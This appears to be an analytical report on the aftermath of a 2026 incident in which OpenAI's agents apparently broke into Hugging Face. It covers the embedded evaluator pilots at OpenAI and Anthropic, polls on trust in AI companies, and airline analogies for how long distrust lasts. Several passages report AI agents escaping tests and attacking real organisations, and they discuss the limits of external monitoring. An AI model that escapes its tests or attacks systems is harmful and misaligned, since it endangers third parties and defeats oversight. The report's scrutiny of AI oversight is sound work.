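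Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied on 15 September that the industry had no need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. If each company can be relied on to hold back a dangerous model, an agreement adds little. But a company that waits alone may lose business to one that doesn't, and under its February policy Anthropic no longer promised to pause in that situation.

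Amodei's call for a slowdown required little sacrifice from Anthropic by itself, and the company was speeding up when he made it. METR, which was examining Anthropic's internal research at the time, estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. A company that thinks it can't safely fall behind would race while asking everyone to slow down, but so would an opportunist that wanted credit for concern, so we can't tell from the speedup whether the call was sincere.

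In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei argued that six weeks is substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He said that no known or suspected incident had prompted the delay.

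Outsiders can't check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its 26 October prospectus, before selling shares to the public. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule probably did move, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products, including two models on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

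Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides what qualifies. An evaluator who could see what employees see could check both the delay and the 14-day rule, so the value of Amodei's later promises depends partly on how well Anthropic keeps its September promise.

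### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days after Amodei's first essay, described what embedded evaluators should be able to do with access comparable to an employee's. They would watch models develop during training, follow decisions about those models, talk to staff directly, and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic admitted that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that nobody has settled how to pay for the evaluators.

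Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic named as a partner, is an awkward choice on that last point. The two companies each expect to invest at least 1 billion dollars in such work over five years, and Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in, or depend on, a company they evaluate. The update, dated 15 October, also announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

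METR's research on Anthropic's speed offers a preview of how this might go, although it began earlier and is separate from the September promise. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions and tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, conceded that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

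McCandlish's reason is plausible, but it would also have applied if the evidence had been embarrassing to Anthropic. Readers have to trust METR's description of evidence they can't see. They have some reason to, because METR also published a disagreement with its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

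### OpenAI's November pilot

OpenAI took about nine weeks to act on Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* appeared on 16 November, the day California sued the company. The suit can't have prompted the whole programme, because one of the assessors, Transluce, had dated its own announcement 13 November. The four assessors have quite different jobs:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
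|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Chooses what to look for within that run; terms of a second assessment still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of finished models | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results on internal-only models |
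| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of such an agreement. Its staff may use a handful of models, including at least one internal OpenAI model, and read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce writes that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, controls what its report says, and will publicly list the requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

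The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is hard to reconcile with the July attack, which involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release. If Transluce found a similar danger in the internal model, it could tell the board's committee but not the public.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has more time but faces similar limits. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards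 Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organisation's right to explain such limits in public an essential part of the deal.

These terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2025) reviewed the safety testing of an OpenAI model in October 2025, it had to submit its post for OpenAI's approval under a nondisclosure agreement. When an evaluator needs a company's approval to publish, readers may never learn what was left out.

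But the terms fall well short of what Altman promised and what Apollo had said it needed. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026), Apollo Research argued that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted the same access as an employee, partly because many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors, but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

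The limits on scope may matter more than the limits on publication. Suppose a company has one serious flaw in one of ten areas, and an evaluator can examine three. If the evaluator chooses them at random, it has a 30 per cent chance of examining the right one. If the company knows where the flaw is and chooses the three areas, the chance can be zero, which makes a clean report meaningless. METR's assessment falls between these cases, since METR can search as it likes but only within one training run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

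OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It has already said it intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company's announcement linked the pilot to the White House accord OpenAI had signed in September. The accord calls only for independent assessments, so OpenAI may be meeting its terms without fulfilling Altman's promise.

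EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, already thought OpenAI's limits on Apollo's access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Outsiders would learn little about OpenAI's models from an inconclusive report, though they would learn something about how much OpenAI was willing to show.

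### What employees can add

Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their own blind spots. Under Apollo's agreement, if an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantial conversation. OpenAI says assessors may ask to speak to other employees. Von Arx also told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

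Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired objected to the pilot. thezvi writes that they had been closely involved in the METR report on the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI said it dismissed them over inappropriate sharing of information with outside safety researchers. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why the auditors needed to do this, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. People who have lost their jobs may judge a former employer harshly, but Transluce's own description of its access supports the main point. The dismissals, whatever the reason for them, may also make remaining staff more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

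Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, also resigned over safety in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested. Giving up shares two months before a stock market listing is strong evidence that he meant what he said. An open letter on safety that laboratory staff signed in July is weaker evidence of sincerity, because signing a letter usually takes less sacrifice than resigning. But Coxon's warning was about the technology, and someone can believe that AI is extremely dangerous while thinking their employer is more careful than most.

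### OpenAI, the technology or the politics

Rivals might have concluded from the July attack that OpenAI was less careful than they had thought, that models like their own were harder to control, or that governments were about to intervene. There is little public sign that they drew the first conclusion. Amodei invited the whole industry to slow down together and accepted OpenAI as a partner in doing so. That is weak evidence of what he thinks of OpenAI, because Anthropic had broken into real organisations by the same kind of accident, and any criticism of OpenAI would have invited the same criticism in return.

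There is stronger evidence that rivals changed their view of the technology. Anthropic suspended tests and training environments and moved staff, all of which required some sacrifice. Its own incidents probably influenced it more than OpenAI's did, because it could read the full records of its own. But it had other reasons for some of these steps. The six-week delay was partly meant to stop thieves from copying its models, and would have made sense even if no agent had ever escaped from a test.

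Political risk would explain the timing and publicity of several acts. Anthropic was about to sell shares and had warned investors about government scrutiny. It also asked Congress for rules that would bind its competitors, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before any leading laboratory could use a new model to build the next. A company would have reason to propose such rules if it feared badly written laws, or if it was worried about the technology and knew its own example wouldn't slow its rivals.

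Decisions that rivals made before they expected anyone to notice would be better evidence of their motives. Google kept its incident out of public view until around 19 September. If its internal records showed that it had tightened its tests well before the press report, concern about the technology would be the more likely reason, whereas changes made only afterwards would more likely reflect concern about public scrutiny.

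## Surveys and customer behaviour before and after the incidents

Some polls published in the weeks after the July attack were conducted before it. On 6 August the consultancy Veleonis released a survey that asked American registered voters which of eight technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Fifty-nine per cent chose none of them or were unsure. The interviews took place between 2 and 4 May, according to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026). On 18 August the Pew Research Center reported that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) dates that survey to June. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, so neither result can be a reaction to the news.

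### Polls in order of fieldwork

The polls also differ in whether they asked people to judge companies, executives or both. *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the advocacy group Demand Progress, asked about the companies that develop AI. So did YouGov's polls in Britain, which Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. A Morning Consult poll published by Tech Oversight (2026) asked about chief executives, as did a CNBC and Generation Lab poll that Lahiri (2026) describes in *AI has failed to win people's trust*. The May survey by the polling firm co/efficient, which Veleonis released, asked about both.

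Most of the other surveys were about the technology itself. Quinnipiac University, in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Annenberg Public Policy Center, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked about it before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. In the autumn, Reuters and Ipsos asked about AI's effect on society (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*), as did ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The AP-NORC Center asked about the speed of development (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

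| Interviews | Poll | Sample and margin of error | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–25 November 2025 | Demand Progress | 2,257 likely US voters, ±2.4 points | Do you trust companies developing AI to prioritise safety adequately? | 12% trust, 70% distrust |
| 17–19 December 2025 | Morning Consult | About 1,800 US voters, ±2 | What is your overall opinion of Sam Altman? | 26% favourable, 30% unfavourable, 44% no opinion |
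| 19–23 March 2026 | Quinnipiac | 1,397 US adults, ±3.3 | How often can you trust information from AI? | 21% most or almost all of the time |
| 2–4 May | co/efficient | 1,566 US registered voters, ±2.5 | Which company do you trust most to develop AI responsibly? | 59% none or unsure |
| June | Pew | 3,488 US adults | Are you more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | 52% more concerned |
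| 16 June–19 July | Annenberg | 1,320 US adults, ±3.5 | What will AI's impact on the US be over ten years? | 39% negative, 18% positive |
| Published mid-August | CNBC and Generation Lab | 1,088 Americans aged 18–34 | Do you trust this executive to act responsibly on AI? | Majorities distrust all nine |
| 17–20 September | Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 US adults, ±3 | Is AI's impact on society positive or negative? | 39% negative, 11% positive |
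| Published 2 October | YouGov | British adults | What is your opinion of AI companies? | 59% unfavourable |
| Published 8 October | AP-NORC | US adults | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast |
| October | ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos | US adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |

Trust in AI companies was low well before July. In November 2025 only 12 per cent of likely voters trusted them to give safety enough priority, so an incident could lower that figure by at most 12 points.

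A yes-or-no question can also miss a large change of opinion. Suppose people say they trust a developer if they think it is more likely than not to be careful. In the earlier invented example, an incident divided the odds that a developer is careful by four. Someone whose belief drops from 0.20 to 0.06 still answers "distrust", and someone whose belief drops from 0.90 to 0.69 still answers "trust". Only people who started between 0.50 and 0.80 change their answer. If few people were in that range in July, a poll could show almost no change even though nearly everyone had become more suspicious.

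### The same question before and after July

The Reuters/Ipsos question about AI's effect on society comes closest to measuring a change, because the pollsters have repeated it since March. In September, 39 per cent gave a negative answer, the largest share so far and up from 36 per cent in August. But both polls came after the attack, and the 3-point rise could be due to chance. If both samples were about the same size, the true change could be anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 7.

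The September interviews also took place just after Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. In the same poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Some respondents may have become more negative because the companies sounded alarmed. The question is also about AI rather than its developers.

Annenberg has the best baseline for measuring the effect of the July attack. It interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March, then reinterviewed 1,241 of them (93 per cent) in June and July. The second round ended on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. Between rounds, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 42 to 39 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

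If Annenberg interviewed the same people a third time, it could compare each person's answers before and after the attack, which is more precise than comparing two separate samples. It could detect a shift of about 4 points in the average. But Annenberg has not asked these people about OpenAI or any other developer, so the new interviews would measure only how their view of AI had changed.

Any such comparison would also have to account for the existing trend in opinion. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), the share of people who did not trust AI at all rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 36 per cent in May 2026, or about one percentage point a month. At that pace, it would have risen another 3 points between July and October without any attack. Pew's measure of concern rose more slowly, from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2026.

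Annual surveys are less helpful because one reading a year can't distinguish changes in July from changes in other months. According to Gallup (2026), Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that, in the same survey, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent to nearly 40 per cent. Only 27 per cent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, but "businesses" includes banks and shops that use chatbots as well as AI developers.

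Comparing polls that use different methods can suggest a large change in opinion that probably didn't happen. Altman's net favourability was −4 in a December 2025 poll and −51 in the co/efficient poll the following May. In the same two polls, the rating of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg fell from −16 to −66. Since both men's ratings fell by about 50 points, though they run different companies, the drop suggests a difference in whom the pollsters reached or how they scored the answers, rather than a collapse in OpenAI's reputation that spring.

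### Jobs, data centres and politics

Several things besides safety incidents were making Americans dislike AI in 2026, and worry about jobs was probably the biggest. In Pew's June survey, 71 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 believe that they or someone they know has lost a job to AI, but adds that research suggests the real share is smaller. People who blame an AI company for a friend's job loss may tell a pollster that they distrust its chief executive whether or not they have heard of Hugging Face.

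Opposition to data centres grew faster than any other attitude Annenberg measured. The share of people against new ones in their area rose from 49 to 61 per cent between its two rounds. Their expectations of AI barely changed, which suggests that people were reacting to local concerns. Half of the voters in the co/efficient poll named electricity, water or other environmental concerns when asked about a nearby project. If this opposition extends to the companies that need the data centres, a developer's ratings could fall even when nothing has gone wrong with its models.

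Political loyalties also affect how people see AI companies. In *Axios Harris Poll 100*, which Axios (2026) published in May, the Harris Poll's John Gerzema said that all AI firms except Anthropic had shifted to the right. In October, 63 per cent of Democrats said AI was bad for society, compared with 47 per cent of Republicans. A company's quarrel with the White House could therefore raise its rating among one party's voters and lower it among the other's, without either group learning anything about its safety work.

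ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* summarises earlier surveys, from 2023 to 2025, in which politics mattered less. Political ideology explained only 2 to 7 per cent of the variation in people's views of AI scientists, against 31 per cent for climate scientists. The main complaint was that AI research has unintended consequences. On that measure, AI scientists scored 2.26 out of 5 in 2024 and 2.33 in 2025, while climate scientists scored 2.99. Many people thus expected something like the July attack, and people who reason consistently learn less from an event they already thought likely.

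In August, Amodei wrote that AI's poor image was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades, and that people suspect companies and governments of always looking for new ways to cheat them (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). Low ratings from before the attack partly support him. But he has an interest in tracing the distrust to older causes, because he runs one of the companies concerned, which had admitted its own break-ins that summer.

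### Whether people tell developers apart

In May, voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably, by 20 points on average, and Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI unfavourably, by 20 to 42 points. Veleonis notes that people know the first group for shopping, phones, search and office software. Google also builds some of the most advanced AI models, but its good rating probably owes more to its search engine than to any judgment of its safety tests. When asked which company develops AI most responsibly, voters again put Google first, but only 10 per cent chose it.

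The executives' ratings were further apart. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was at −3, Amodei at −33, Altman at −51 and Zuckerberg at −66. Morning Consult also found that seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust in the United States over the year to May. xAI fell most, by 5.5 points, while Google's Gemini gained 6. This variation suggests that trust in AI doesn't simply rise and fall as a whole.

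Only weeks after OpenAI had admitted its role in the attack, Altman was the second most trusted of the nine executives in CNBC's August poll of young adults, TechSpot reports. He was trusted by 31 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for Nadella, who came first. About 75 per cent distrusted Amodei, which puts him some 6 points behind Altman. Amodei had rated better than Altman in the May poll, but comparing the two polls does not show that the attack helped OpenAI.

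The difference may have more to do with who was polled and what answers were counted. The May poll covered registered voters of all ages, while the August poll covered only people under 35. In August, 35 per cent trusted Nadella and 65 per cent distrusted him. These figures add up to 100, so the pollsters seem to have offered no "don't know" option or left those answers out. In December, 44 per cent of voters had no opinion of Altman, compared with only 18 per cent for Zuckerberg. If young people had to choose about someone they had never heard of, many would probably say they didn't trust him. Amodei and Palantir's Alex Karp, whom 81 per cent distrusted, may have done badly partly because fewer people know them.

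The pollsters didn't ask about Anthropic, Google or Meta in the same words before and after July, so these polls can't show whether OpenAI's attack lowered trust in its rivals. The distrust of all nine executives could reflect such a spillover, but it could equally reflect the general distrust that already existed in May. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents of their own by mid-August, so any later fall in their ratings could be due to their own conduct.

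American and British polls also don't represent all the customers of a company that sells worldwide. Morning Consult found that trust in ChatGPT and Gemini rose in nearly every market it tracked, and that distrust was almost entirely confined to rich English-speaking countries. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that even in Britain, tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular than AI firms.

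### What customers did

Most surveys show AI use rising over the year before the attack, although some people should have used it less if they were acting on their distrust. Between April and November 2025, the share of Americans who used AI daily for personal tasks rose from 14 to 21 per cent, and the share who never used it for them fell from 51 to 38 per cent, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Quinnipiac found that 51 per cent used AI for research in March 2026, up from 37 per cent in April 2025.

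Annenberg's panel then reported using AI less. The share who had used it almost every day in the past month fell from 22 per cent in February and March to 16 per cent in June and July, and the share who had not used it at all rose from 16 to 21 per cent. The change is probably too large to be due to chance. Daily use fell most among people under 30, from 25 to 14 per cent, which might be because students were on holiday. But student holidays can't explain the fall from 17 to 11 per cent among people over 65. OpenAI's confession didn't cause the decline either, because it came after the interviews. Someone who compared March with September could easily have blamed the July attack for a decline that had already happened.

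Total users and revenue are even harder to interpret when a company is growing fast. A developer with 1,000 business customers that gains 80 a month and loses 20 grows by 6 per cent that month. If an incident triples its losses to 60, it still grows by 2 per cent and can still report record sales. Outsiders would need separate figures for customers gained and lost to see the change. Young companies also often publish "annualised" revenue, typically the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, which is an unaudited projection rather than a year's actual income. Business contracts tend to run for a year or more, so a company that lost faith in its supplier in July might not leave until the following spring.

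YouGov's satisfaction scores do separate people who use a chatbot from those who have stopped. РБК-Україна's *Не ChatGPT*, from a Ukrainian news site, gives the scores for 2026:

| Chatbot | All who have used it | Current users | Former users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 56.2 | 74.5 | 21.8 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 46.0 | 66.6 | 2.9 |

Former ChatGPT users think much less of it than former Claude users think of Claude. If the overall score for each product is an average of the scores from current and former users, weighted by the size of each group, then roughly 32 per cent of people who had used ChatGPT had stopped, compared with 35 per cent for Claude. This suggests ChatGPT was not losing an unusual share of its users. YouGov attributes the difference in satisfaction to people choosing a specialised tool like Claude deliberately, while a mass product attracts many who try it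 and are disappointed. The scores measure the quality of people's experience, so they don't directly measure trust in OpenAI.

Users reportedly moved from ChatGPT to Claude in early 2026, when Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Customers might well switch over a company's conduct, but a surge in downloads of Claude would be weak evidence that they had. A person can install a second chatbot and keep the first, and a company in the headlines attracts curious people, many of whom may not have known it before. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a March survey of 2,187 registered voters on whether such companies are generally known at all. If people did switch, they were taking sides in a political argument about the military, and they might not do the same after a security failure that all the leading developers shared.

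### Why people use what they don't trust

One reason people can use AI more while still distrusting it is that they check its output. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 76 per cent of respondents to Quinnipiac's March poll said they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. That share had barely changed since April 2025, although many more people were using AI. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports that 81 per cent wanted medical scans read by both AI and humans, even when told that AI could outperform humans at the task. If trust means relying on something without checking it, these people are using AI without trusting it. Morning Consult adds that most consumers trust *themselves* to use AI, so they may feel that a careless developer can't do them much harm, though their checks don't protect third parties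 such as Hugging Face.

Another reason is that each user gets the benefit of the product personally, while the risk is shared by everyone. In October, 57 per cent of Americans said AI was bad for society, yet 50 per cent said it was good for them personally. At least 7 per cent must have held both views, and the true share could be much larger. Holding both is reasonable. Suppose a subscription is worth 20 dollars a month to each user, and each would pay 50 dollars a month to be free of the risk the developer creates. If everyone cancelled, everyone would be 30 dollars better off. But one person who cancels alone loses the 20 dollars and leaves the risk unchanged. Someone in this position will keep the product and vote for regulation. That fits the Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 55 per cent said it would be good to slow AI development and 13 per cent said it would be bad.

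Customers may also stay because they see no better alternative. In May, most voters could not name a company they trusted most on responsible AI. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed incidents in testing, so a customer who left one for another had little reason to expect greater safety. Most private users could have stopped using these products altogether, but that would have been much harder for an office that had built its work around one. Habit also keeps people from switching. Learning a new chatbot and moving old conversations across takes an evening, and many people put off such tasks however they feel about the company.

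Others may not know about the incidents. In Annenberg's summer survey, 24 per cent of adults had heard little or nothing about AI in general, and presumably far fewer people follow particular security incidents. In October, 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, but someone could get that belief from a film, without having heard that it had happened or which company was responsible.

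Averages may also hide a link between use and trust. According to Hale, 41 per cent of Britons who use AI daily view AI companies favourably and 34 per cent unfavourably, while 76 per cent of those who never use it view them unfavourably. Good experiences may make people like the companies, or people who dislike the companies may refuse to use their products. If the second explanation is right, distrust affects behaviour mostly by keeping people from starting to use AI. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that about half of Britons use AI every week despite their concerns. Regular use was less common in America in February, when 63 per cent had tried AI, 23 per cent used it regularly and 58 per cent had little or no trust in it, according to YouGov (2026).

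### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different about who would leave and when:

| If people stay because of | Then one should see |
|---|---|
| Habit | Existing customers stay, but new customers increasingly choose a rival |
| Lack of alternatives | Departures jump when a developer with a better record offers a comparable product |
| Shared risk | People who know about the attack keep their subscriptions and support stricter rules |
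| Not knowing | People who learn of the attack from a researcher become more likely to leave |

Developers already hold most of the data for the first two rows. They know how many customers cancel each month, how long each had been a customer and often the reason they gave. If OpenAI published weekly cancellations for 2026, separately for private users and businesses, outsiders could see whether they rose after 21 July, after the reports about the German wiki in September, or only when a rival cut its prices. A payment company or an app that tracks household spending could follow the same people from one developer to another, which would be even more useful.

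The last two rows need surveys that ask what people know before asking what they think. Pollsters could ask which company's agents attacked Hugging Face, then compare people who answer correctly with people who don't. But people who follow the news also differ in other ways, so it would be better to tell a random half of a group of subscribers about the attack and compare how many in each half still subscribe a few months later.

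Two YouGov questions from the autumn would be worth repeating. In September, *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026) asked Britons about AI companies' ability to control their models and prevent their use for hacking confidential data. This is mainly about competence, although it combines the risk of a model escaping its developer's control with the risk of a criminal using one. On 13 November, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans about the heads of major AI companies, which is closer to asking about integrity. Both questions were asked after the attack, so they can't measure the original loss of trust. Repeating them could measure recovery or the effect of the next incident, particularly if YouGov asked the same people both questions and named each company separately.

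Even with ratings of each company, comparing OpenAI with a rival could understate the damage to OpenAI, because the attack may have lowered trust in the rival too. The comparison would cancel out worries about jobs and data centres, which affect both companies, but it would also cancel out this spillover. Suppose OpenAI's rating falls by 8 points and Google's by 5, and those general worries account for 2 points of each. The attack then lowered OpenAI's rating by 6 points and Google's by 3, but the comparison gives only 3 points, half the real damage to OpenAI. An analyst would need a third company that people blame for lost jobs and new data centres but don't think of as an AI developer, and such a company may be hard to find.

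## Evidence from other industries on how long distrust lasts

Researchers have followed some airlines, carmakers and power companies for years after they lost public trust. Their estimates of how long the distrust lasted depend heavily on what they measured, because sales, share prices and survey answers fall by different amounts after the same event and recover at different speeds.

### Passengers who came back

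*Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) estimated how many people would have flown with an airline if one of its planes had not crashed, and compared that with how many did. Before 1978, when the US government still controlled fares and routes, crashes had little or no effect on demand. For later crashes, the paper found weak evidence of a temporary drop in demand, which cost the airline about 15 per cent of one month's revenue.

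Passengers have not avoided particular aircraft for long either. In INFORMS's *When Boeing's 737 MAX Returns to the Skies* (2020), the aviation researcher Arnold Barnett describes two crashes of the DC-10, a wide-body jet. In 1979 one crashed on take-off in Chicago, killing everyone on board, and regulators grounded the model for more than a month. Within six months, passenger numbers showed no sign that Americans were avoiding it. A mechanical failure brought down another DC-10 in Iowa in July 1989, and by the end of the year passengers had practically stopped avoiding the model.

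Air travel recovered more slowly from the attacks of 11 September 2001. In August 2002, US airlines carried 9 per cent fewer passengers than a year earlier, and about 13 per cent fewer than if their earlier growth had continued. Barnett attributes the difference to passengers' fear that another attack could come at any time, whereas a grounded aircraft flies again only when experts agree that its maker has fixed it. A recession and longer security queues probably contributed too.

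The Boeing 737 MAX was a hard test for this explanation. Two crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and US regulators grounded the model for 20 months. In Boeing's surveys of December 2019, more than 40 per cent of potential travellers planned to avoid it. Barnett predicted that it would fly full anyway. *U.S. fliers less familiar with Boeing 737 MAX crashes two years on* (Kahn and Rucinski, 2020) reports a poll from a year later, in which more than half of Americans said they would probably avoid the MAX after being told about the crashes. But *The 737 Max Is Back* (Russell and Unnikrishnan, 2021) reports that half a year after the plane's return, most passengers didn't know they were on a MAX, and those who did seemed not to care.

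That finding comes from reporting rather than booking counts, which would be hard to interpret. The pandemic had emptied many flights. According to *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing* (Divakaruni and Navarro, 2025), the grounding had also taken away Boeing's most fuel-efficient plane of that size, which raised airlines' costs and cut the number of seats they could sell. Fares and passenger numbers therefore reflect more than distrust. Airlines would surely have noticed a boycott by half their customers, but they could have missed a small one.

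People can sincerely tell a pollster they will avoid a company and then not do so. In 2017, after officers injured a passenger while dragging him off a United Airlines flight, people who knew of the incident said by 79 to 21 per cent that they would choose American Airlines over United, all else being equal. Forty-four per cent said they would pay 30 per cent more and change planes on the way to avoid United. United's traffic and profits nevertheless rose. Competing flights are seldom equal in all other respects, and Barnett points out that pricing software automatically makes an unpopular flight cheaper. A passenger who then has an uneventful trip has less reason to avoid the airline next time.

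Many passengers had also forgotten the MAX crashes or never knew about them. In December 2020 only 39 per cent of American adults were familiar with the crashes, down from about half in an earlier poll. AccuWeather reports that 25 per cent had little or no confidence in the plane, 31 per cent were confident and 44 per cent were unsure. Someone who boards a MAX without knowing its history isn't doing so because they expect Boeing to be careful, so full planes are poor evidence that trust has returned.

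### Seven years of ratings for Boeing

The Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly survey of opinion about the best-known US companies, shows a much slower recovery. Boeing's score had begun to improve after the two crashes when, in January 2024, a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in mid-air. Axios' *Boeing isn't grounding airline reputations* (2024) reports that the score fell 10 points in a year to its lowest ever. By 2025 it was 13 points below its 2019 level, and Boeing ranked 90th for trust and ethics, according to Axios' *Culture wars and scandals drag down corporate reputations* (2025). The score rose 3.5 points in May 2026, according to Stagwell, which owns the Harris Poll. That would leave it 9 or 10 points below its 2019 level.

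The latest rise may be partly due to chance. About 325 people rate each company, according to Axios (2026). If individual ratings vary by around 20 points, chance alone can move a company's score by about 3 points from one year to the next. In 2026, Harris also changed the attributes it asks about, although it found that this altered scores by only 0.1 points on average.

The panel blowout interrupted Boeing's recovery, so it is impossible to say how long the original loss of trust would have lasted. Morning Consult's *Boeing 737 Max 9 Blowout Blemishes Consumer Trust in the Air Giant* reports that Boeing had been earning back trust when the blowout happened, almost five years after the second crash. Its net trust, the share of people who trust it minus the share who don't, then dropped from 32 to 20 points within weeks.

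Distrust of Boeing did not spread to the airlines that flew its planes. Alaska Airlines, which was flying the damaged MAX 9, entered the Axios Harris ranking for the first time that year, at number 50, and trust was among its highest scores. Its chief executive had demanded better quality from Boeing on television. A business that builds its products on another company's AI model might also escape blame for that company's accident, particularly if it publicly criticizes that company. Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, had been gaining trust among Americans since the middle of 2019.

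### What a fall in the share price measures

According to Azinheira, Boeing's shares closed at a record $440.62 on 1 March 2019, nine days before the second 737 MAX crash. They had not regained that price by the end of 2024. The pandemic, rather than distrust, caused much of the shortfall by stopping airlines from buying planes and leaving Boeing with heavy debts.

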